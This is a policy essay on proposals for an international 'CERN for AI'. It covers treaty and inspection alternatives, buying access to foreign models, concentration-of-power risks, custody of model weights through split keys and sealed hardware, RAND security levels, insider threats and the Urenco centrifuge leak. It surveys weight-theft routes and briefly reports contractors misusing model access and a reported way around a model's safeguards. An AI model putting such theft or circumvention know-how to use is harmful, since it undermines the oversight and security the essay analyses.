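Supporters of a joint laboratory mostly want safer AI or reliable access to it, and governments could pursue either aim without building one. Treaties and inspections might do more for safety, and a good contract might secure access sooner. Some critics also argue that a joint laboratory would make the world more dangerous.

### Rules before laboratories

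Some AI safety campaigners call the "CERN for AI" a distraction. The name covers several very different institutions, and they think the ones governments might accept would add little safety. European politicians are most interested in a new laboratory that builds its own models, but it would start well behind the American companies, which would carry on as before. A centre that only did safety research would also be fairly easy to set up, but no company would have to act on its findings.

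The campaigners would support merging the leading companies' projects and pausing development elsewhere. They see almost no chance of this because the heads of rival companies do not want to work together, and they expect that even a smaller company such as Mistral would refuse. They would rather ask governments directly for a treaty setting "red lines" that no developer may cross, followed by an inspection agency to check compliance.

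The argument against a joint laboratory rests on two premises. The first is that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, so more research would change little. The second is that a catastrophe could be only months or years away, too soon for an institution that needs a decade to produce results. Anyone who thinks researchers do not yet know how to make a very capable model safe will reject the first premise. On that view, a treaty only gives researchers more time to find out how.

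Past agreements do not show which step should come first. The campaigners point to the protection of the ozone layer, where a general convention came before the detailed limits of the Montreal Protocol. They also cite nuclear weapons, but in that case the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Rules have some political momentum. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Three times as many countries signed this call as launched EFAI, though signing a statement commits a government to much less than paying for a laboratory does.

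*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how an inspection agency could grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models. Governments would then agree on common safeguards, let an International AI Agency monitor states' compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would prevent states outside the system from importing large numbers of advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join.

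Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The test protects trade secrets because auditors learn only whether a chip is in use. But for the same reason, it can't distinguish a banned training run from lawful work.

Supporters of a treaty recognise this difficulty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, lists verification and the response to cheating as problems that need more research. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, think AI and nuclear technology are too different for the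 IAEA to serve as a model at all.

Inspection also has limits where it is well established. The IAEA had inspected Iranian nuclear sites for many years when Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025. Brundage concluded in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that a similar agency for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises.

Belfield responds to the distraction argument by supporting both institutions. The agency would assure governments that nobody was training a dangerous model in secret. The United States, its allies and leading companies would do their frontier training together at sites with strict security. The Future of Life Institute, which recommended a $15,000 grant for the idea, calls them "two reinforcing institutions" in its summary.

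Belfield also ranks this allied project against private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are one researcher's judgement, offered as a contribution to an open debate. But the last place on feasibility supports one of the campaigners' points, that governments should not wait for a laboratory before agreeing on rules.

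They may not agree on rules either. Leicht, in *Threading the Needle*, has argued that conditions might never be right for international governance that prevents harm in advance. A more selective approach might have better prospects. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from the fact that international cooperation is complex and costly, and ask where it is worth the trouble. They look for four conditions:

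- harm that crosses borders
- companies that can move to countries with weaker rules
- states that differ widely in their ability to govern AI
- national rules that have to work together

Dennis and colleagues applied this test to nine policy areas and found strong benefits in, for example, international oversight of companies that provide computing power. This finding supports the inspection agency more than the laboratory. However, none of the test's four conditions covers sharing a cost too large for one country, which is the main economic reason for building a model jointly.

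The distraction argument is therefore convincing against a laboratory meant only to make everyone's AI safer, but much weaker against one meant to give its members a model, because a treaty wouldn't give them one.

### Buying, bargaining and specialising

A middle power can try to buy access to frontier models instead of building them. In the February 2026 post *Import Imperatives*, Leicht called building them a waste of time and resources on a "low-margin, winner-takes-all" part of the industry. Leicht recommended that a government develop some less advanced models and sign several overlapping contracts for the best foreign ones, so that losing one supplier would not be a disaster. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by an independent group of experts, also focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models, because a successful European frontier project would cost so much.

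Buying makes most sense if several companies sell similar models and prices keep falling. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* argues that developers may then capture little of the economic value, with most of it going to the firms that use AI best. Europe could then do well by adopting AI quickly and keeping its suppliers competing. If one company pulls far ahead, its customers lose most of their bargaining power.

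A Chatham House paper on AI sovereignty describes four strategies for middle powers. They can specialise in something others need, align with one superpower, share resources with each other, or hedge by using several suppliers.

Alignment, the option furthest from a joint laboratory, means committing to American or Chinese suppliers in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and security. The United Arab Emirates did this with capital and energy to offer. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme, and obtained access to advanced models. A country with less to offer would probably get worse terms.

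According to the Chatham House paper, a superpower's junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. The partner may have to accept the superpower's standards and values, and it loses access to the rival superpower's technology and markets. "Alignment is not a hedge", the paper warns, because it depends on one superpower remaining willing and able to provide access for many years. The paper advises governments to put the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending access, and to keep enough engineers at home to switch suppliers.

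Japan's approach is closer to hedging. It uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services but also invests in Japanese-language models for government. Hedging requires skilled staff who can make systems from different suppliers work together, and mixing American, Chinese and European suppliers can make all of them suspicious.

The Netherlands shows the value of specialising, since every maker of the most advanced chips needs ASML's machines. But such an advantage is hard to plan and can easily be lost. In 2014 Google bought the British AI company DeepMind for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss, although it looked at the time like a sign of confidence in British AI.

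Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) combines several of these strategies. It argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI, and should instead keep enough capacity to have a real choice. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", they would pool whatever needs scale and keep national control over how they use it. They would still buy from American companies, but no single supplier could force a political concession by cutting them off.

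Brookings sees the best opportunity in physical and industrial AI, such as systems that run hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. American companies are less dominant there than in general-purpose models. China is a strong competitor, with 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, so it would probably undercut middle powers on price. But a government may refuse to let a cheaper Chinese system control its power grid.

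Governments could create a market for these systems by buying them. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Committing 1% of that to the coalition's systems would provide €20 billion a year, whereas the EU's July 2026 tender for AI "gigafactories" offered up to €10 billion in public money. Brookings wants such commitments to be binding, as the early orders for Airbus were, and open to suppliers from every participating country.

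This argument is against trying to match the frontier, not against all joint development. Brookings lists major training runs among the things middle powers could share, but doubts the commercial case for another general-purpose model when near-frontier Chinese models are available very cheaply.

Critics of a laboratory disagree about how hard middle powers should bargain. The newsletter writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that middle powers jointly use their control of essential parts of the AI supply chain to demand access to frontier models before they consider building any. *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests making access to European data or manufacturing conditional on signing the EU's AI Code of Practice. Brookings would not use such leverage at all, for fear of provoking a confrontation.

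The record so far suggests that Washington bargains harder. According to ECFR, President Trump has already used the threat of chip export restrictions to make the EU weaken its digital regulation. guywj acknowledges that a bargaining coalition would also need about as much political commitment as Leicht's plan for a laboratory. It would cost much less, though, and governments could still build a laboratory if the coalition failed.

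Leicht, who made the case for importing in February, has since given one of the best replies to it. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that most countries without their own frontier models will bear all the risks of AI and gain few of its benefits. According to the interviewer, Reed, Leicht now wants a group of allied democracies to build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. One reason is that a seller, or its government, can withdraw a service that the buyer's economy has come to depend on, as happened briefly with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

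A weaker home-grown model may not be enough in an emergency. Experts consulted by the EU's AI Office called models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute", according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. They recommended securing access through trusted partners, and some said Europe should also make a few risky bets of its own.

The alternative, investing in physical and industrial AI, would also be expensive. Brookings expects a credible effort to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, roughly what Leicht would spend on frontier models. But the spending Brookings describes would also pay for electricity, semiconductors and factory equipment, which would remain useful even if the coalition's models were mediocre. A frontier laboratory that fell behind would leave the coalition with fewer useful assets. Leicht also complains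 that nobody who wants to reach the frontier has worked out how to protect the project from American coercion and a voter backlash at the same time.

### When a laboratory could do harm

A joint laboratory might also add to the race it was meant to slow. Competing projects each have a reason to build quickly and neglect safety, as Hadshar and Davidson explain in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). If a European or middle-power laboratory came close to the frontier, the American companies would have one more rival. Its member governments, having spent billions to catch up, might also be less willing to support a pause.

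This objection applies mainly to a laboratory that succeeds. A project several generations behind the leading companies would give them little reason to hurry. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible.

Brundage's plan to merge existing efforts would avoid this problem. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt it would slow the wider race. China might respond by merging its own projects, which could cancel the larger lead that Brundage and MacAskill hope for. China might also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be harder to pause at the crucial moment.

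Opponents worry mainly that a joint laboratory would concentrate power. A single Western project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial need to sell its best models to the public. It would also work more closely with the US government than several companies would, which would make a coup easier. The danger is greatest if AI improves very quickly, because the first project to build AGI could then determine what happens to the rest of the world, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*.

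Rules could limit this power, for instance by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a project can abandon a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they stress that they are very uncertain and think nobody should be confident that it would do more good than harm.

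MacAskill's proposal that no government could decrypt the weights alone is a partial answer, though it fails if anybody keeps a second, unencrypted copy.

The objections about racing and concentrated power apply to different plans. A new laboratory built by middle powers would add a competitor but spread power more widely, while a merger of existing laboratories would remove competitors and concentrate power. A critic who raises both objections against the same laboratory has to explain how it could dominate everyone else while being too weak to restrain the leaders.

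Critics of either plan can still object that international projects are slow. Belfield compares the proposed allied project to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies, and notes that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns. An EU envoy said Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). EFAI plans to start work in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Brookings does not expect the EU's first gigafactories to operate until roughly mid-2028, after the envoy's deadline.

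Supporters can answer that institutions need not take years to set up, since EuroHPC was running within ten months. Brookings also rejects the idea that middle powers must succeed within months, and argues that they should start now because it expects building capacity to take years. If the deadline is eighteen months, treaties and industrial strategies may also come too late. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) recommended monitoring whether existing governance efforts organised themselves well enough, but that advice suited a slower period in AI.

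### The facts in dispute

Sceptics and supporters differ partly in what they value, but much of their disagreement depends on four factual questions.

- **Security.** Can several governments protect a model from a major intelligence service better than a company can? Belfield expects an allied project to be more secure than a company and less secure than a national project. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to rob but also a more tempting target.
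- **Reliability of access.** How likely are foreign suppliers to cut off a paying customer, and would a joint laboratory be much safer? Noetra, a Japanese industrial AI project that Brookings admires, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on an American supplier.
- **Cost.** Could a laboratory reach the frontier with a few billion euros and better ideas, or would it need something like Leicht's $500 billion? Buying looks much more sensible if the higher figure is right.
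- **Willingness of governments.** Would they keep paying if the first model disappointed, and share control of one that succeeded? They might also have to resist American pressure. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, told governments that joining Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain initiative, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The letter may never have gone out, but Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica.

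## Who would hold the weights, and whether they could be kept safe

A consortium could avoid the custody problem by publishing its weights. If it wants to keep the model for its members, it has to store the weights somewhere, and almost any choice gives one member more power than the rest. Seven states that owned a model together, for example, would have four main options for storing it.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can copy the weights | Who can switch the model off | Who can seize it |
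|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site in one host state | The site's operator | Staff with access to the file | The operator, or the host by cutting the power | The host |
| A copy in each member state | Every member | Every member | Each member, but only its own copy | Each member, at home |
| One site, with the key split among members | The operator, after enough members unlock the file | Enough members together, or anyone who can read the running chips | The operator, members who withhold their shares at the next start, or the host by cutting the power | The host, but the stored file is unreadable |
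| Sealed equipment that the host may not open | The consortium, or the host within fixed limits | Whoever controls the equipment's keys | The consortium by remote command, or the host by cutting the power | The host, but it must break the seals to reach the weights |

A single site is the cheapest to guard. If an ordinary member leaves, the operator closes its accounts and the weights stay at the site, but if the host leaves, the other six lose the model. A treaty can make the site inviolable, like an embassy. Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 for a data centre there that holds copies of Estonian state records. An agreement like this makes a seizure more politically damaging, but it would not stop soldiers from taking the site. RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists armed break-ins and military takeovers among 38 ways of stealing them.

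Giving every member a copy of the weights removes the host's power over the others, but a member can then leave with a working model, and nobody could confirm that it had deleted its copy if ordered to. The others could withhold only the next model, so expulsion would be a strong threat only while the consortium's models were improving quickly. Copies held by partners can also leak. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of the company's models.

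With sealed equipment, the host provides the building, electricity and guards, while the consortium's own technicians install and repair the machines. The chips hold the encryption keys and erase them if someone tampers with the casing. Several members could each house a set of this equipment and use the model at home without being able to copy it. If a host left, the consortium would send a command to erase the weights, and the host would keep only the hardware. The security of this arrangement depends on the seals, because a host can spend as long as it likes trying to break them.

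### Splitting the key

Under the remaining arrangement, one site stores the weights in encrypted form and each member holds a share of the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The organisers draw a line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each member one point on it. The first member gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two members can use their points to redraw the line and find the key. One point alone does not reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. To require five members, the organisers use a curve that takes five points to determine.

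If the consortium has seven members and any five can unlock the weights, then:

- Five members can collude to extract the weights, whatever the other two want.
- Three members can block the model's use, because the other four are one share short.
- If three members leave and take their shares with them, the remaining four are locked out unless the consortium has reissued the key.

Changing the number of shares needed makes some of these dangers smaller and others larger.

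| Shares needed to unlock, out of seven | Members who can block use | Departures the others can survive without a new key |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

A spare key would prevent a lockout, but whoever held it could open the file alone. RAND's benchmark for its highest security level rules out any system for recovering lost keys. The consortium would therefore have to issue a new key whenever a member left, while it still had five shares.

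When a member left, the consortium would have to encrypt the weights again under a new key and destroy the earlier version. If it only handed out new shares of the old key, the old shares would still open the old encrypted file. Five members that left one by one over several years could then pool their old shares and open the model, provided one of them had kept the file.

The arithmetic also assumes that members decide independently. If one powerful state can pressure four others into providing their shares, it controls the weights under a rule that requires five.

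### When the model is running

Encryption protects the weights in storage, but they must be readable inside the chips that use them to answer a request. Methods for calculating with encrypted data exist but have been far too slow for a frontier model.

The draft standard for Level 5 security by Thiergart and colleagues is designed to keep the unencrypted weights inside the chip. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would encrypt it again before sending it out. Each chip would also send distant parties a signed proof of its identity and the software it was running, a technique called remote attestation. Members could check this proof before releasing their shares. They would have to trust the company that built the signing keys into the chips, which today would probably be American.

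Current chips do not meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, and a host would have physical access. Once five members had unlocked the model and it was running, a host that could read the chips' memory could copy the weights without any shares.

Forethought's safeguard against an American takeover is a six-of-nine rule for unlocking the weights. Placing half of the project's machines in the United States weakens this safeguard, because the weights would be readable there whenever those machines ran the model.

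A consortium could program the chips to erase the key every day unless enough members renewed it. Under the five-of-seven rule, three members could then stop a running model within a day rather than wait for the next restart. But a host that had already copied the weights could still use them. A communications failure might also shut down a service that hospitals or armed forces relied on.

### How much risk each copy adds

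Full copies avoid these complications but create more opportunities for theft. If each of seven copies has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. Over five years it would be 51%, compared with 10% for a single copy.

In reality the risks are linked, because sites with the same chips and software have the same flaws. In 2017 the WannaCry attack exploited a flaw in Windows and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If a shared flaw meant that thieves could steal the model from either all seven sites or none, the chance of losing it would stay at 2%, and seven stolen copies would do no more damage than one. An intelligence service also has a limited number of skilled people, so it might attack only one site however many there were.

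If seven states each held a copy of the weights, an attacker would probably target the least secure site. If six sites each had a 2% risk of theft and the seventh had a 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft would be about 20%. The thieves might also learn from one break-in how the other sites defend themselves. Unequal security seems to matter more, though, because seven states are unlikely to have equally good security teams. RAND warns that an extra, less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

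### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Its benchmarks draw on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what the benchmark requires |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who try easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
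| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services in their ordinary operations | Hardware limits on data leaving the site, four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable services in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

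A limit on outgoing data could slow the theft of a frontier model's weights because the files are so large. Suppose the weights fill five terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte leave the site each second. A thief using the whole connection would need 58 days to copy them. One megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words, so the connection could still carry answers to many users. But RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits would work without harming legitimate use.

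They also disagreed about the top levels. Some thought Level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Levels 4 and 5 therefore reflect informed opinion about what would work and have not been tested as complete systems. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5.

Since then, plans have advanced more than security has. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below Level 3.

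Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal points out that Anthropic said in its own August risk report that its current safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

The companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they have recruited former intelligence staff, reportedly including people from the CIA. The group behind the draft Level 5 standard wants developers to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to, starting in 2028 or 2029. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly Level 4 once AI does nearly all AI research without people, but AI Lab Watch noted that this was only a recommendation.

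A consortium could therefore match the leading companies' security and still fail to stop state attackers. If its model was no better than theirs, a spy service might steal from whichever laboratory was easiest to breach. But a consortium that promised its members exclusive use of the best model would need security Level 4 or 5, and would have to reach it as a new organisation.

The draft standard would also restrict where a consortium could work. Each store of readable weights would have to be in a single facility, and staff would have to carry large transfers between facilities on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues think this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. That would be a serious obstacle to the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, which would allow up to five sites, and to any coalition that wanted to spread training among its members.

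### Staff from many states

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major danger. Intelligence services can bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own people hired. A company can treat every foreign service as an outsider, but in a consortium the services of all seven owners would have a legitimate interest in the laboratory and fellow citizens working there. A government that feared losing access might want a secret copy as insurance. To get one, it could appeal to an employee's patriotism or pressure the employee's relatives at home.

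Careful vetting of staff would help keep the weights safe. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of clearance, based on how close a job is to the weights, but doubt that a private employer can investigate people thoroughly enough. A government-owned consortium would have an advantage if its members trusted one another's checks, but each state knows most about its own citizens and may not want to explain why it rejected one. Forethought's proposal starts with the Five Eyes countries partly because they already share secrets.

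Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could be secure only if the number of people with access was in the low tens. If 28 people had access, each of the seven states could have four of them. The draft standard requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the most sensitive areas. A consortium's laboratory could be safer than a national one in this respect, because it could also require the two to come from different states, so that no government could steal the weights by recruiting only its own citizens.

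Most researchers would not need direct access to the weights. They could submit code, which security staff would test and sign before it ran on the protected machines. Under the draft, nobody could write and run code interactively there. Scientists used to trying things out quickly might dislike this enough to work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including more countries in MAGIC may make it less secure.

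The laboratory's methods would be harder to protect than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways of stealing this knowledge, some of which can be passed on through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. If a laboratory wants visiting researchers to take new skills home, as CAIRNE does, its members need to agree in advance which skills those researchers may take.

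Contractors can also gain unauthorized access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights.

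### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge designs

A contractor was also the source of the most damaging leak from a multinational technology consortium. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which separates the atoms that most easily sustain a chain reaction from the slightly heavier ones. They can make fuel for power stations or, with much more enrichment, material for bombs.

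The three countries' company, Urenco, sells uranium enrichment to electricity producers around the world. Its managers run the business, while a joint committee of the three governments supervises security and transfers of technology. The committee decides unanimously, so each government has a veto.

Urenco has lasted for more than half a century, which is good evidence that states can jointly own a dangerous technology and make money from it. Its founders had some advantages that an AI consortium might lack. There were only three, and their military aims did not conflict, since Britain already had nuclear weapons and the other two had agreed not to acquire them. Urenco could also sell enriched uranium without revealing how its machines worked.

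The partners had each brought their own centrifuge designs, so their engineers had to read one another's secret documents. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who knew German and Dutch, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. In the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant helping to translate reports on an advanced German centrifuge, although he had only a limited clearance. India had tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan had written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help.

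Khan's colleague Frits Veerman became suspicious after seeing secret drawings at Khan's home and warned their employer, FDO. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. In December Khan travelled to Pakistan on leave and did not come back. He took centrifuge designs and information about the companies that supplied the parts.

The theft shows that guarding a building well does little to protect secrets that have to be shared. Khan worked for an outside firm and got his best material because the partners needed a translator. An AI consortium would have similar weak points in its cloud suppliers, data-labelling firms and the engineers who adapt the model for each member.

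The official response was also poor. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because the agency wanted to watch him. If so, an ally's intelligence service put its own aims ahead of the consortium's security. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. A consortium needs to settle in advance who investigates a suspect and which country's courts can try the case.

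Pakistan used the designs to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One theft therefore helped four countries, but each still had to buy or make precise components and learn to run the machines, which took years. Stolen weights could spread much faster, since each new holder would need only suitable chips.

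Urenco later put centrifuges in other countries without sharing the technology. The governments agreed the terms in treaties with the United States in 1992 and France in 2005. A plant in New Mexico opened in 2010, and a French one at Tricastin began production the following year. Urenco and the French nuclear company Orano each own half of Enrichment Technology Company, which makes the centrifuges. Orano operates the French plant, feeding in uranium and collecting the enriched product, but it may not look inside the machines or learn how to make them.

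France accepted these terms despite having nuclear weapons and long experience of enrichment, because the new plant would use about one-fiftieth as much electricity as the old one. This is the closest precedent for sealed AI equipment, and it shows that a capable state will run machines it is not allowed to open if they are much better than its own. French co-ownership of the manufacturer probably helped too, since France would share the loss if the secrets leaked. An AI consortium could likewise give each host part ownership of the model.

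Seals on AI equipment would have to be stronger than those on centrifuges. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons, so they had little military reason to steal the centrifuge design. A government that opened a centrifuge would also still have to learn to build thousands of them, but it could get a whole AI model by extracting the weights from one set of chips.

### What a departing member may take

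Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. If four of the nine founders left with their parts of the encrypted weights, the other five could not unlock the model. Any treaty that splits the weights or the key needs a notice period long enough to issue new shares.

During a long notice period, a state that has decided to leave would remain inside the laboratory for months with a strong reason to copy what it could. The treaty could let the state's public services use the model until it left but end its access to new methods and sensitive areas on the day it gave notice, although its researchers would still remember what they had learned.

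The departing state would also want something in return for the money it had paid. Letting it keep a copy of the weights would be the simplest settlement but would end the others' control of that model. Giving it hosted access for a few more years would protect the weights but leave it dependent on the partners it had just left. Sealed equipment running the last version it had helped pay for might be a fair compromise, if the seals were secure enough. Generous exit terms would make states more willing both to join and to leave.

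The host's departure needs the strictest rules, because the other six members could lose the weights and the chips that run them at once. The six could keep a second encrypted copy of the weights in another country, with enough chips to run it. Together they would hold more than the five key shares needed to unlock the copy, and nobody could read it with fewer. This would remove much of the host's power, but the members would have to pay for a second site.

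The second copy would be only as safe as its encryption. On 2 December 2026 American security agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026). Later decryption matters less for model weights than for diplomatic secrets, because frontier models go out of date quickly. A consortium could accept encryption that might fail in ten years, but it would need to be confident that nobody could break it while the model was still among the best.

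## Whether members and non-members could count on access

A state that holds no copy of the weights can use a joint model only as long as somebody else allows it. Most countries would be in that position under almost any plan. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative whose main purpose would be to give such countries access.

The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies. It could build its own models but could also buy access from existing developers, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries. Ho and colleagues argue that companies may serve poor countries badly. The companies' models may not work well in local languages, their prices may be too high, and they may refuse the deeper access that local developers need because they fear imitation.

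A more speculative aim is to offer safe models to states that agree to regulate AI strictly or limit its military use. A neutral group with capable models might also make it less dangerous for a state to fall behind in an AI race.

Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help poor countries much. The Collaborative would also have to support local businesses and pay for education and infrastructure, and other kinds of development aid might do more good for the same money. They also worry about spreading dangerous technology, because a model that can find and fix security flaws in a power grid can also help someone attack it. They suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only states that have accepted common rules.

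Dennis, Manning and colleagues calculated in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access. Companies could charge less in poor countries, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

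Dennis and colleagues also warn that governments can use sharing to coerce other countries. If a country builds its public services around a foreign model, the supplier's government could threaten to cut off access. A government could even restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

Some uncertainty about access is hard to avoid if access is supposed to encourage good behaviour. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists sharing AI resources as a way to persuade states far from the frontier to sign an agreement. But access can reward compliance only if the supplier can withhold it, which means no recipient can fully rely on it.

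Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because it builds on knowledge that many societies created and partly because nobody chooses where they are born. They treat having a say in governing the technology as a separate matter. If they are right, a consortium that cut off a country to punish its government would also deny its people something they were owed.

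### What an outsider could be promised

A consortium could offer non-members at least five things, and some are much easier to take back than others.

| Promise | What the consortium could take back | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model over a network | The whole service | Overnight |
| A share of revenue | Future payments | At the next payment date |
| A custom version | The whole version if the consortium runs it, or only updates if the outsider has the weights | Overnight, or at the next update |
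| A vote later | The vote, until it takes effect | Whenever members delay it or change the terms |
| Published weights | Future releases only | At the next release |

A custom version on sealed equipment in the outsider's own country is no safer than hosted access if the consortium can erase it remotely.

Revenue is more flexible than access, since a government can spend it on anything, but the amount might be small. Forethought's plan reserves 10% of the equity in its AGI project for countries in good standing. If 190 countries with eight billion people qualified and the project made a profit of $100 billion, a country of 50 million would receive about $58 million, or little more than a dollar per person.

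Promises to share money also have a poor record. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, but by the start of 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

A future vote is worth most when the treaty sets its date, just as Intelsat's founders set a date for renegotiating their agreement. Under Forethought's plan, other countries could buy in later, but a two-thirds majority could reject an applicant willing to pay and follow the rules.

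### How access changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to about 50 selected organisations. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic had good reason to be cautious because attackers could use the same skill, but a power company that was not selected could not buy access.

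The US government went further on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to deny two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered the weakness minor.

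Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored it for some American organisations. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the government published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. Foreign businesses and governments lost access to the models without warning and had no claim under their contracts, because the supplier was obeying the law.

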